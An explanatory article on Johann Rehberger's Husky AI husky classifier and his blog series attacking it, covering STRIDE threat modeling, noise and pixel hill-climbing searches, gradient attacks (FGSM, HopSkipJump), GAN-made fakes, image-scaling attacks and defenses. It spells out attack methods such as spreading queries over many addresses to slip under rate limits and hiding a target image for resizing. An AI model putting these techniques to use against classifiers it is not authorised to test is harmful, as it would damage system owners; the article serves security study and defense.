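# Husky AI and the Machine Learning Attack Series by Johann Rehberger

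## The Husky AI classifier and its threat model

Husky AI is a small image classifier that the security researcher Johann Rehberger built in 2020 so that he could attack it. A visitor uploads a picture to a website and receives a score for how likely it is to show a husky. Rehberger described how he built and then attacked the system in the Machine Learning Attack Series on his blog, Embrace The Red. Husky AI serves as a small-scale stand-in for a commercial product, with parts including training pictures, a stored network, a web server and login keys, any of which an attacker can target.

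Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. For a classifier, the examples are inputs labeled with the right answers. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. Because those numbers then determine what the program does, an attacker has options that ordinary software does not offer, such as searching for inputs that the program misclassifies or corrupting the examples before training starts.

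Rehberger came to the subject from security. According to his speaker profile at CCC, the German hacker association, he founded red teams in Microsoft's Azure Data division and at Uber. The profile lists him as Red Team Director at the games company Electronic Arts. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Between Uber and Electronic Arts, he worked as an independent security and software engineer, according to Packt, the publisher of his book on red teaming.

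The series began on 1 September 2020. Of the 22 entries on the *Huskyai* page of wunderwuzzi (Rehberger's pen name), 17 had appeared by 26 November 2020, when he published an index of the series. Later entries include an August 2021 post on Counterfit, a Microsoft attack tool, and two posts on booby-trapped model files, from August 2022 and May 2024. In Embrace The Red's *The machine learning pipeline and attacks*, Rehberger states that he wrote for people who know security testing but are newer to machine learning. He was still learning machine learning himself, from Andrew Ng's online courses, and the posts include his false starts.

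### The network

Embrace The Red's *Husky AI* describes how the classifier was built. Rehberger collected pictures through Bing's image search and cleaned them by hand, leaving about 1,300 huskies and 3,000 other pictures, including other dogs, people and objects. He sorted them into folders named "husky" and "nothusky", and the training software takes each picture's label from its folder name. A separate pair of folders holds the validation images. The network never trains on these, so they can be used to measure how well it classifies new pictures.

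Rehberger's first network had a single layer and reached an accuracy of about 62%, which he already considered good. That seems generous, because a program that always answered "not a husky" would have been right about 70% of the time if the validation images had the same proportion of huskies as the whole collection.

Rehberger settled on a convolutional network. It takes a 128 by 128 pixel colour image and passes it through three convolution layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters. Each layer slides its 3 by 3 pixel filters across the image and records where each filter's pattern appears. After each layer, a pooling step halves the width and height, and during training a dropout step switches off 40% of the values at random so that the network does not rely too much on a few of them. When Rehberger examined some of the filters, they seemed to respond mainly to the pointed ears.

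The last pooling step outputs a 14 by 14 grid with 128 values at each position, or 25,088 numbers. Two dense layers follow, in which every neuron receives every number from the layer before. The first has 128 neurons, so it needs 25,088 × 128 weights and 128 constants, or 3,211,392 parameters. That is 97% of the network's 3,304,769 parameters, while the three convolution layers together have less than 3%.

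After a few hours of training, this network reached a validation accuracy in the mid 70s, not far above the 70% it might have scored by rejecting every picture. The larger gain came from image augmentation, which alters the training pictures on the fly. Rehberger used it to shear, zoom, mirror and rotate them by up to 30 degrees, so the network rarely trained on the same picture twice. Accuracy rose to about 84%. He considered this good enough for the purpose and noted that starting from a pre-trained network would have improved it further.

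The last layer is a single neuron, and later calculations depend on how it works. Each of the 128 neurons before it delivers a number a, which is zero or positive. The last neuron multiplies each of these by a weight w, adds up the products, adds a constant b that goes by the name of bias, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂₈a₁₂₈

score = sigmoid(z + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

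The result is the Husky score. A picture counts as a husky if its score is above 0.5, which happens whenever z + b is positive, because sigmoid(0) is 0.5. For example, z + b = 2 gives a score of 0.88, and z + b = −2 gives 0.12. The weighted sum z depends on the picture, but the bias b is the same for all pictures, so anyone who can raise b raises the score of every picture.

After training, Rehberger saves the network to a model file, huskymodel.h5, which contains the layout of its layers and its learned parameters.

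### From an upload to a score

Putting the network on a website took Rehberger longer than he had planned. He had wanted to write the server in Go, but found TensorFlow (the library he had trained with) awkward to use from Go, so he used Python instead. In the setup he describes in Embrace The Red's *MLOps*, a gateway running the web server nginx receives the upload and forwards it over an encrypted internal connection to a small Python server.

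The Python server converts the picture to red, green and blue values and resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels, the network's input size. (The choice of resizing library matters for one of the attacks.) The server divides each value by 255 to bring it between 0 and 1, then runs the network. It multiplies the score by 100, rounds it to two decimal places and returns the result to the visitor in a short JSON message. It keeps the picture in memory and does not write it to disk. To protect users' privacy, Rehberger does not use uploads for further training.

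The precision of the score helps an attacker. A visitor who changes a picture slightly can see the score move by as little as a hundredth of a percentage point and tell whether the change helped. This signal disappears only at the extremes. When z + b falls below about −9.9, for example, the server returns 0.00 whatever the picture. Microsoft's guidance on machine learning threats, published the year before, recommends rounding such values because most honest callers don't need several decimals.

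The other detail is a single line of code that loads the model file from disk when the server starts, without checking who made the file or whether anyone has changed it since. Rehberger immediately noted that an attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden change that serves the attacker, just by overwriting the file.

### Ninety-six threats, and the ten on the list

A threat model is a structured list of which parts of a system an attacker could target, how they could do it, and what defenses are in place. Rehberger diagrammed Husky AI's components and the data flowing between them in Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which automatically proposes threats for each component and proposed 96 for this system. In Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, he acknowledges engineers' usual complaint that the tool is noisy and repetitive, but he values it for turning up things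 people forget.

Rehberger sorted the threats using STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme named after the initials of its six categories. Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else, tampering is unauthorised change, and repudiation is denying an action one has taken. Information disclosure is a leak, denial of service stops the system from working, and elevation of privilege gives an attacker rights he should not have. Rehberger's rule of thumb is to look for at least one threat in each category for every asset. He adds that people tend to forget repudiation. If someone replaces the model in production and later denies it, the owner cannot prove otherwise without a trustworthy record of who did what.

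He names six core assets:

- the training and validation images
- the public web interface
- the stored model
- the Jupyter notebook, a document of runnable code in which he experiments
- the key that gives access to Bing's image search
- the SSH access and keys, with which engineers log in to the machines remotely

An appendix sets out the 19 threats that he considered most significant across these six. Each entry gives a STRIDE category, a description, the state of the defences and a "red team opportunity", which is a way to test the threat. For example, Rehberger assigns changes to the model file to four categories: tampering, spoofing, denial of service and repudiation. He doesn't explain the last three, but the reasons are easy to reconstruct. The server may accept a changed file as the original, a broken file denies service, and an intruder who leaves no trace can deny having made the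 change. As possible defences he lists signing the file, keeping hashes (short fingerprints that reveal any change) and logging access. None of these defences was in place yet, and he rates the mitigation as weak. The red team opportunity is to tamper with the model by planting a backdoor or retraining it.

Most of the SSH threats count as mitigated, because the system accepts only keys and Rehberger does not expose the login service widely. Four of the 19 entries have a weak defence or none. Three of those concern the model itself: changing its file, denying having changed it, and searching by brute force for pictures that it gets wrong. The fourth is a malformed picture that crashes the image-processing code. Rehberger, an experienced security engineer, seems to have secured the familiar parts by habit and left the unfamiliar ones open.

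Rehberger drew nine threats from this that he wanted to build attacks for. The first three are variations on getting a wrong answer out of the public interface, and he added the third later to treat it in more depth. The list in Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* post on brute forcing includes a tenth threat, the use of artificially generated husky pictures.

| Threat | STRIDE category in the appendix | State of defence | Post |
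|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-forcing images to find wrong predictions | Tampering | Not mitigated | 9 September 2020 |
| The same with a guided search | Tampering | Not mitigated | 13 September 2020 |
| Altering existing images so that the model misclassifies them | Tampering | Not mitigated | 16 September 2020 |
| Reading the model file | Information disclosure | Accepted risk | 10 October 2020 |
| Changing the model file | Tampering, spoofing, denial of service, repudiation | Weak | 18 September 2020 |
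| Denying the change | Repudiation | Not mitigated | 10 November 2020 |
| Poisoning third-party libraries | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Partial | None |
| Tampering with training images on disk | Tampering | Partial | None |
| Planting a backdoor in the notebook | Tampering, elevation of privilege, information disclosure | Judged strong enough | By November 2020 |
| Generating fake husky images | No entry | No entry | 25 November 2020 |

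The theft of the model file is an accepted risk only because Husky AI is a demonstration. A company whose model is its product would assess that risk very differently. Rehberger says he would have published the file himself if it hadn't exceeded GitHub's upload limit, and the *Husky AI* repository on Hugging Face now offers the models and the server code.

### What the series leaves out

Johann Rehberger's index, *Machine Learning Attack Series*, lists no post devoted to poisoned libraries or poisoned training images. The second omission is more serious. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh et al., 2019), guidance for Microsoft's engineers, calls data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning because standard ways of detecting it are lacking and so many developers train on unvetted public data. Husky AI was trained in much the same way.

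Husky AI's threat model covers some ways of tampering with the training data. Since uploads never enter the training data, a visitor cannot poison the classifier by sending in mislabelled pictures. An encrypted connection protects the pictures downloaded from Bing against changes in transit, and file permissions protect them on disk. But the encrypted connection only guarantees that the pictures came from Bing's servers, and Bing finds them on other people's websites. None of the threat model's 19 entries covers someone who publishes misleading pictures for Bing to pick up. Rehberger cleaned the pictures by hand, which would have caught crude cases but perhaps not subtle ones.

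Rehberger also suggests storing hashes of the training images. These would reveal changes to an image, but Husky AI uses folder names as labels, so moving an image from "nothusky" to "husky" would change its label without changing its hash. To detect this, the hashes would also have to cover each image's folder.

Rehberger left two other attacks, model inversion and membership inference, for a possible later version of the classifier. Model inversion reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, and membership inference determines whether a particular record was in that data. Either could do real harm if the model were trained on medical records. Leaving them out matters little here because they would reveal dog pictures that anyone can find on Bing.

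### Does STRIDE fit?

Most of the threats fit easily into the six categories. The exception was what Rehberger calls perturbation attacks, in which the attacker sends the model crafted images until it gives a wrong answer. Strictly, a perturbation is a change to the pixels of an existing image, and an image altered on purpose to fool a model is an adversarial example, but Rehberger also uses the word "perturbation" for brute-forced images. He says he had difficulty categorizing these attacks. In the body of his post he classifies them as spoofing, because the adversary tricks the algorithm, but in the appendix he classifies them as tampering.

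Marshall and colleagues at Microsoft had already classified perturbation attacks differently, dividing them into four variants and giving each a parallel in traditional security. They compare an attack that produces a wrong answer of the attacker's choice to remote elevation of privilege, because the attacker now controls the model, and they rate its severity as critical. They compare attacks that only cause errors or lower the model's confidence to temporary denial of service. Together, Rehberger and Microsoft place this one family of attacks in four of the six categories.

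Adam Shostack, who wrote a well-known book on threat modeling, reviewed the Microsoft documents in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He would not generally expect analysts using STRIDE to discover perturbation attacks without special training. Rehberger's experience supports this, though it is only one case. He mentions seeing the term "perturbation attack" throughout the literature he was reading, so he already knew of the attack and used STRIDE to categorize it.

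Shostack leaned towards tampering. His example was a hospital X-ray to which someone adds noise so that a healthy scan looks abnormal. Microsoft had described this attack as needing no special privileges, but Shostack objected that the attacker needs them to get the altered file back into the hospital's image store. That objection is sound for the hospital but not for Husky AI, where the attacker owns the picture and submits it through a form open to everyone, so nobody's data has been tampered with. Shostack also gave the broader advice to draw the system and mark where the attacker stands, which explains this difference better than any of the category names.

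Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI* (2021) adapts STRIDE to machine learning more systematically. Each STRIDE category violates a desirable property. For example, tampering violates integrity, and denial of service violates availability. *STRIDE-AI* keeps the categories but redefines the properties to suit machine learning. A model is available, for instance, if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise. The analyst then goes through the system's assets one at a time, asks how each could fail, and identifies which properties the failure would violate.

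The scheme gives a security team a procedure, but it does not settle how to classify perturbation attacks. Mauri and Damiani list these attacks under raw data, an asset they associate with spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They leave out tampering, even though they describe the attacker as stealthily modifying the data. Mauri and Damiani (2022) give clearer guidance in the extended version, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, where they explain that availability implies a model whose learned boundary between the classes is essentially correct. On that reading, a rabbit misclassified as a husky is a denial of service, which is defensible but not the first category a security engineer would consider.

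The label's practical use is to suggest a remedy. Spoofing calls for authentication and tampering for integrity checks, but neither would stop an ordinary visitor from uploading an odd picture. In the entry, Rehberger proposes limiting the rate of uploads, a defence more naturally associated with denial of service. He arrived at it from the description of the attack, with no visible use of the category.

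Language models have since become the main concern, and Shostack has chosen to give them a separate list rather than extend STRIDE further. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) offers what he calls a STRIDE analog for the parts of a system that consist of a language model. One reason, given on the Shostack + Friends Blog, is that engineers who worked through the existing catalogues of AI threats kept arriving at problems they already knew from STRIDE.

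### The model as one asset among several

That overlap is also the main argument of Rehberger's series. Only one of his six core assets is the model, and the SSH keys and the web interface would appear in the threat model of any website. Rehberger concludes in the index post that many well-known intrusion techniques, such as exploiting weak access control and widely exposed credentials, threaten machine learning systems alongside the specialised ones. Marshall and colleagues go further, arguing that the software layers beneath a model are still easier to compromise than the learning layer.

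Neither source measures this, and the question can't be settled from Husky AI because its owner guarded the logins better than the model. The threat model does show how the two kinds of attack connect. A visitor who knows only the web interface has to search for a picture that the network misclassifies, and each success yields one wrong answer. An intruder who has stolen an engineer's SSH key and can write to the server's disk can replace the model file, and the server will load the replacement.

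## Attacks that use the classifier's scores or gradients

The Husky AI website gives visitors one number per upload, the Husky score. Someone with the model file can also compute the gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel to raise the score. Rehberger tried attacks using the score and attacks using the gradient in September and October 2020. In August 2021 he added an attack that needs only to know whether the classifier labels an image a husky.

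### Blank canvases and static

Johann Rehberger started with the extreme inputs that a software tester would try first. An all-black picture correctly scored low, but an all-white one passed as a husky. He then tried the solid shades from 0 to 255, and 30 to 40 of them passed too. He had also planned to generate pictures of random pixels in a loop until one scored above 0.5, but so many passed that the loop was hardly necessary.

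Part of the reason is that the network has no "neither" output, and its training pictures gave it little information about blank canvases. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a more general account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed a particular object, such as a cat. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which such pictures vary. At 32 by 32 pixels, the number was about 10 for real photographs of one kind of object and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the pictures that an ordinary network classified as that object. Most of those pictures looked like static. They did not test Husky AI, but the random-pixel images it classified as huskies fit the pattern.

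Rehberger responded with adversarial training, which means training the model further on attack images with their correct labels. He used three images (one random, one black, one white), all labelled as not huskies. After one round of training, the white image still scored 0.53, so he trained for longer. He then ran about 100,000 new random images through the model, and the highest score was about 0.30. He found that "still a bit high" and considered adding more random images to the training data.

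The test is weaker than the number of pictures suggests. Each picture consists of 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 random values, and the differences average out over so many values, so the mean brightness typically varies by only about a third of one level on the 255-level scale. A network that detects local patterns and pools them will respond to all 100,000 pictures in much the same way.

### Three searches with noise

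Four days later, Rehberger attacked the retrained model with three short searches. He says each used ten queries, but the loops in the published code make 10, 20 and 11.

In the first search, Rehberger tried ten random pictures. The best scored 0.236 and became the base image for the other two searches. In the second, he added uniform random noise to the base image or subtracted it, at ten different strengths, and reached 0.499, just short of being classified as a husky. In the third, he drew the noise from a normal distribution, an idea he took from Michael Kissner's *Hacking Neural Networks*, and reached 0.807.

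The third search drew noise from a distribution with a standard deviation of one brightness level and a mean that rose from 0 to 250 in steps of 25. In effect, Rehberger brightened the whole picture by a fixed amount and added barely visible noise. The 100,000 random pictures could not have revealed this weakness because they all had nearly the same brightness.

It is less clear whether the picture that scored 0.807 would have fooled the website. Rehberger mentions a small number of calls to the API, the interface programs use to query the site, but the third listing calls the model directly. The listing also cannot run as printed, because it reads the model's answer as if it had come from the website.

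The difference matters because nothing in the listing keeps the pixels within range. If every value rises by 100 levels, about two fifths of them exceed 255, the maximum in an ordinary picture file. Rehberger's upload function converts the values to 8 bits without clipping them, and on most machines values that are too high then wrap around to dark ones. The wrapped pixels would still be random, so their score should have stayed near that of the first search. The jump to 0.807 therefore suggests a direct call, but the overview at the end of the post shows the same 0.807 coming from the upload function. It is unclear from the published code which one produced the score, and the same is true of the 0.499.

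Rehberger then trained the model for five rounds on the best picture from each search. The pictures' scores fell to 0.0009, 0.0007 and 0.0010, and he concluded that guessing a husky now looked rather difficult. He does not show a new search against the retrained model.

### Turning a plush rabbit into a husky

Rehberger next targeted Shadowbunny, a picture of a plush rabbit with a Husky score of 0.00038. He tried four times to alter the picture so that the model would classify it as a husky.

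Rehberger first slid 32-by-32-pixel blocks across the picture to find where they raised the score. The blocks were white, black, random, or a miniature husky. Combining all four, each in its best position, gave a score of 3.14%, but the blocks were plainly visible.

The second and third attempts use hill climbing. The attacker changes a small spot in the picture and asks for the score. If the score is higher than the best so far, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise undoes it. This repeats until the score passes 0.5. In the second attempt, Rehberger worked through the picture in order, placing grey blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. This succeeded, but took between 800 and more than 5,000 calls, depending on the size of the blocks and the distance between them. He also found that the colour made a big difference.

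In the third attempt, Rehberger turned randomly chosen single pixels black. The score passed 50% after 451 calls. Since each call tests one pixel and the rule discards those that don't help, fewer than 3% of the picture's 16,384 pixels changed. The script stops at 50%, so his earlier idea of accepting only pictures that score above 60% would probably have lengthened the attack without preventing it.

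Hill climbing depends on seeing small improvements. The scores in these posts have up to eight decimals, far more than the rounded scores from the web server in Rehberger's earlier post. On that server, Shadowbunny would start at 0.04%, and a change would have to raise the true score by about 18% before the displayed score rose to 0.05%. At first, many useful pixel changes would leave the displayed score the same. An attack on a server that rounds would therefore probably need more than the 451 calls, and coarser rounding would slow the attacker further.

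### Five requests a minute

After the first round of attacks, Rehberger limited how often a visitor could query the website. One of the settings he published allows five requests a minute, plus a burst of ten. According to nginx's *Module ngx_http_limit_req_module*, the limit applies to a key, typically a single IP address. A visitor who exceeds it gets an error message instead of a score. Rehberger hit this limit himself during the noise searches and had to add pauses to his scripts.

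Dividing the number of calls by five gives the time an attack takes. This ignores the burst, which saves about two minutes.

| Attack | Calls | One address | 100 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random black pixels | 451 | 90 minutes | 1 minute |
| Sequential probing | 5,000 | 17 hours | 10 minutes |
| Random pictures | 100,000 | 14 days | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Rehberger avoided the wait by running the 100,000 random pictures and the longer Shadowbunny attacks against a local copy of the model, which he calls a testing shortcut. He points out that a real attacker could train an imitation of the model, break in and steal the model file, or be patient. He also notes that a motivated attacker might use many IP addresses, especially where visitors don't have to log in. If the 451 calls were spread over 50 addresses, each address would send nine or ten, which fits within the allowed burst, so the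 limit would not delay them.

Rate limiting works against blind guessing from one machine but is much less effective against the random-pixel attack, which one patient attacker could finish in an afternoon.

### Following the gradient

An attacker who has the model file no longer needs to test pixels one by one. Training a network uses a loss, which measures how far the network's answer is from the label, and the gradient of that loss, which shows how to change each weight to reduce it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image. TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* explains that this gradient shows how much each pixel contributes to the loss and is quick to compute.

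FGSM stands for fast gradient sign method, the best-known attack of this kind. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.4.0*, give the version that steers towards a chosen label:

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss for the target label)

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so every colour value moves by the same amount ε, in whichever direction makes "husky" more likely. The attack then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. It takes a single gradient calculation.

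Rehberger discusses this method in his fourth attempt on Shadowbunny, but his code instead takes 40 small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. It uses Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts each value's step according to its recent gradients. With Rehberger's setting, a step is roughly 0.0008, so 40 steps can change a colour value by about 0.032, or 8 of 255 levels. The score rose to nearly 90%. Slight colour changes are visible in the white areas at the upper left.

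Rehberger ran the fast gradient sign method on 22 October 2020 with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM originally created. He set ε to 0.04, which moves a colour value by about 10 levels. One step raised the score from 0.002 to 66%, but the white background was visibly no longer pure white.

Such small changes add up because there are so many of them. Raising the score from 0.002 to 0.66 means raising the network's internal sum, before it is converted to a score, by about 6.9. Each of the 49,152 colour values needs to contribute only 0.00014 of that on average.

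The 40-step loop reached a higher score with a smaller change, as expected, because a gradient is only accurate near the picture for which it was calculated, and the loop recalculates it as the picture changes. But the two runs are not strictly comparable. Shadowbunny's starting score was 0.0004 in one and 0.002 in the other, so the model or the way the picture was loaded had probably changed in between.

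The toolbox asks for a target label y. Rehberger passed 0.9, but was puzzled to find that the attack worked whatever value he gave. The form of the gradient may explain this. For the loss he used in his own loop, the gradient equals (score − y) times the gradient of the internal sum. With a score of 0.002, any y above 0.002 makes (score − y) negative, and the sign function discards its size, so targets of 0.1 and 0.9 produce the same picture. A target of exactly 0 should push the score down instead, unless the toolbox converts the label first.

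### An attack that needs only the verdict

If the precise score helps the attacker, the owner could hide it and return only "husky" or "not a husky". HopSkipJump, the attack that Rehberger tried in August 2021, works without the score. He ran it with Microsoft's tool *Counterfit*, which the company describes as an automation layer for assessing the security of machine learning systems. Counterfit gathers attacks from existing libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, under one set of commands.

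*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies, such as the original with heavy noise added. The attack moves this picture towards the original until it is just on the wrong side of the boundary between the two answers. It then tries many tiny random changes and records which ones change the model's answer. Averaging these results gives an estimate of the gradient's direction without using any scores. The attack steps in that direction, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original, and repeats.

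In Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*, Rehberger describes a quick run that produced an adversarial Shadowbunny, again against the local model file, not the website. The picture came out "pretty strongly perturbed", and he expected better results from adjusting the settings. He doesn't give a final score or the number of queries, but the number of queries can be estimated from the default settings he lists. The attack makes 100 × √t random changes in step t, or about 24,000 queries over 50 steps, plus some for finding the boundary. At five requests a minute, that would take one address more than three days, compared with 90 minutes for the random black pixels. Hiding the score would therefore make an attack considerably slower, but still possible.

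The strong perturbation is a little surprising. For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, Chen and colleagues report a median change after 20,000 queries that works out to about half a brightness level per colour value. Rehberger's code may partly explain the difference. It passes only the first picture of each batch to the model, so if Counterfit submitted several at once, they would all have received the first picture's result, and the direction estimated from them would have been useless.

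### How far the retraining protects

Rehberger's retraining clearly works on the pictures he used for it, but the series gives a reason to doubt that it does much more. After the first retraining, the model classified none of 100,000 random pictures as a husky. Rehberger then tried a few dozen pictures of a slightly different kind, and the model classified one as a husky, at least when he fed them straight to it. He did not run even that test after the second retraining.

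Retraining may also have made the model worse at recognizing real huskies. All the extra pictures were non-huskies, and training can easily lower their scores by reducing the last neuron's bias b, which would lower the scores of real huskies as well. Rehberger was not worried about overfitting, because the attack images look nothing like huskies, but he gives no accuracy for the retrained models. Mixing the attack images with the ordinary training pictures would have been safer.

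Larger experiments also show that a classifier retrained to block one attack may not resist others, and that the protection depends heavily on which attack supplied the images. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) compares classifiers retrained on images from different attacks. Under the platform's own attack, a classifier retrained against an attack called SimBA still had an error rate of 88.6%, and one retrained against the Square attack had an error rate of 97.8%. The classifier retrained on the platform's images was better protected against the other two attacks, with error rates of 7.8% under SimBA and 51.6% under Square.

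Serious adversarial training takes much more than three pictures and five rounds. It generates new attack images against the current state of the network throughout training, so the network is always training on attacks that still work against it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four strong classifiers trained this way, three of them for 300 passes through the data. The best classified 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 62.3% under a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by at most 4 levels, half of what Rehberger's 40-step loop allowed.

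## Attacks prepared without access to the classifier

The searches and gradient attacks needed either the model file or many queries to the classifier. Rehberger also tried three attacks that someone can prepare on their own computer and deliver in a single upload. He reused pictures that had fooled other networks, generated fake husky pictures, and hid a husky inside a larger picture. Rate limiting doesn't help against these attacks, because each needs only one request.

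### Pictures made to fool other networks

An attacker who lacks the model file can compute gradients on a different network, make an adversarial example for it, and hope that the example also works on the target. This is called transfer. Johann Rehberger cites the paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues that introduced the fast gradient sign method, which reports that adversarial examples made for one model often also work on others. They attribute this to networks learning similar functions when trained for the same task, so a change that pushes a picture across one network's decision boundary tends to push it across another's.

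Rehberger made pictures that ResNet50 and MobileNet, two freely available networks, misclassified as huskies. None of the pictures fooled Husky AI. In his post of 10 October 2020, he doesn't say how many he tried or how strongly he altered them.

The failure is not very surprising, because the networks perform different tasks. ResNet50 and MobileNet sort photographs into 1,000 categories, while Husky AI learned to answer a single yes-or-no question from about 4,300 pictures. Picture size probably matters too, because ResNet50 takes 224 by 224 pixels, and shrinking an altered picture to Husky AI's 128 by 128 blends neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine patterns. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, similarly found that attacks computed on an ordinary network did not transfer to a commercial image service run by Tencent, so they used an adversarially trained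 ResNet-50.

A better stand-in would be a copy of Husky AI. *Knockoff Nets*, the other paper Rehberger cites, describes how an attacker can make one by sending pictures to the target, recording its outputs, and training a new network on the pairs. The attacker then has his own model file and can follow its gradient. As of the October post, Rehberger had not managed this against Husky AI.

The website's rate limit would slow the copying only slightly. At five requests a minute, an attacker could get scores for 4,300 pictures, as many as Rehberger originally collected, in a little over 14 hours. Each score would also be more informative than Rehberger's own yes-or-no labels. It is unknown whether 4,300 scores would be enough for a useful copy.

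### Huskies that never existed

Rehberger set transfer aside and turned to generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which he was learning about in an online course. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns random noise into a picture, and the discriminator estimates whether a picture is real or generated. In the original form, both train on the same quantity:

V = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

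Here x is a real photograph, z is random noise, G(z) is the picture the generator makes from z, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a picture is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. If the two stay roughly in balance, the generated pictures become harder to tell from real ones.

The generator and discriminator often don't stay in balance. Rehberger first tried a DCGAN, a basic design built from convolution layers, but it failed through mode collapse, in which the generator produces much the same picture whatever noise it receives. He then tried a WGAN, which replaces the discriminator's real-or-fake estimate with an open-ended score to make training steadier. His best pictures came from Nvidia's StyleGAN2-ADA, which suits small collections because it uses image augmentation, as Rehberger had done for the classifier. He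 trained it on husky photographs resized to 512 by 512 pixels. Some of the results had misplaced legs, which he attributed to having too few training pictures that showed legs.

Rehberger uploaded one of the good fakes to Husky AI, which classified it as a husky. He wondered whether this was only because the generator and the classifier had learned from the same pictures, so he tried similar fakes on other services, and Google's Vision AI also accepted one. The two training sets may not have matched exactly, because his code unpacks an archive named for 1,600 huskies, while his account of the classifier mentions 1,300.

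The doubt about shared pictures is reasonable. The generator learned to imitate the same husky pictures that the classifier learned from, so its output should score highly if it works at all. Google presumably trained its system on other photographs, so shared pictures are unlikely to explain that result. The simpler explanation for both results is that the picture looks like a husky.

It is therefore hard to call either result an error. Husky AI's task is to recognise pictures of huskies, and a convincing picture counts even if the dog does not exist. An attacker who only needs a high score could upload an ordinary photograph of a husky, which requires no training. A fake becomes an attack when the owner treats the score as evidence of something else, for example when a pet insurer accepts a photograph as proof that a customer has a dog. The insurer would need a separate classifier, trained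 on different data, to detect generated pictures.

### A husky hidden in a larger picture

In the image scaling attack, a person looking at the full-size upload sees one picture and the classifier receives another. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen et al., 2019) introduced the attack and demonstrated it on image services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. In one example, the picture looks like a sheep, but Baidu's service classified it as a grey wolf with a score of 0.94.

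The attack exploits the resizing step that comes before the network. If a visitor uploads a picture of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels and the server shrinks it to 128 by 128, each new pixel stands for a block of 10 by 10 old ones. By default, OpenCV, a widely used image library, uses a bilinear method that computes the new pixel from 2 by 2 neighbours near the middle of the block and ignores the other 96. An attacker can therefore control the whole shrunken picture by changing only those four pixels in every block, which leaves 96% of the large picture as it was.

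Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, published in 2020, give the general rule:

share of pixels read ≤ (kernel width / reduction factor)²

The kernel width is the number of neighbouring pixels that the method combines in each direction. With a width of 2, the method reads (2/10)², or 4%, of the original image's pixels in a tenfold reduction and 16% in a fivefold one. In a twofold reduction it reads every pixel, so the attacker cannot hide anything.

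To build the attack picture, a program looks for the smallest change Δ to a harmless picture S that turns its shrunken version into the target T:

minimise ‖Δ‖², subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

ε is a small tolerance. This problem does not involve the classifier, so the attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the final size. Gao and colleagues note that a few hundred queries are enough to work out both if a service keeps them secret.

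Rehberger came across the work of Quiring and colleagues while preparing a talk, and used their published code to hide a husky in another image. Up close, the altered image was covered in odd dots, which disappeared when he viewed it at a smaller size. When OpenCV shrank it to 128 by 128 pixels with default settings, the resulting image showed the husky.

The attack did not work on Husky AI's website. Rehberger had started with OpenCV but switched early to PIL, another image library. He no longer remembered why, but called the switch lucky.

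As with the fake huskies, a successful attack on the website would have gained the attacker little, because no person looks at the uploads and an attacker could send the husky undisguised. The disguise matters when a person also checks the full-size picture, as moderators and people who clean training data do.

### Which resizing methods are safe

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries to find the kernel widths. Applying their rule to a tenfold reduction gives the number of pixels that each method reads out of every 100:

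| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 4 | 4 | All |
| Bicubic | 16 | 16 | All |
| Lanczos | 64 | Not offered | All |
| Area | All | All | All |

For programs that use OpenCV, Rehberger recommends changing the interpolation setting. This works only if the new setting is area scaling, which averages every pixel in the block with equal weight. Switching to bicubic raises the number of pixels used from 4 to 16, but the attack still works. Lanczos uses 64, but most of them carry little weight and so add little protection. Quiring and colleagues found its results comparable to bicubic's.

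Pillow, the maintained version of PIL, widens the kernel as the reduction grows. According to Pillow's *2.7.0* release notes, its bilinear and bicubic methods have taken every source pixel into account since that version. Nearest neighbour does not, and it was the default for resizing until Pillow 7, when the default changed to bicubic, according to the *7.0.0 (2020-01-02)* release notes. The server code in Embrace The Red's post on running the model doesn't specify a method, so Husky AI's safety depended on the version of Pillow as well as the choice of library. With Pillow 6, the server would have read one pixel in 100, fewer than with OpenCV. Rehberger doesn't state his version, but he built the system in 2020, and his failed attack is consistent with version 7 or later.

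Despite the new default, Pillow still uses nearest neighbour for black-and-white pictures and for those that store their colours in a palette, as GIF files do. This doesn't affect Husky AI, because its server converts every upload to full colour before resizing it.

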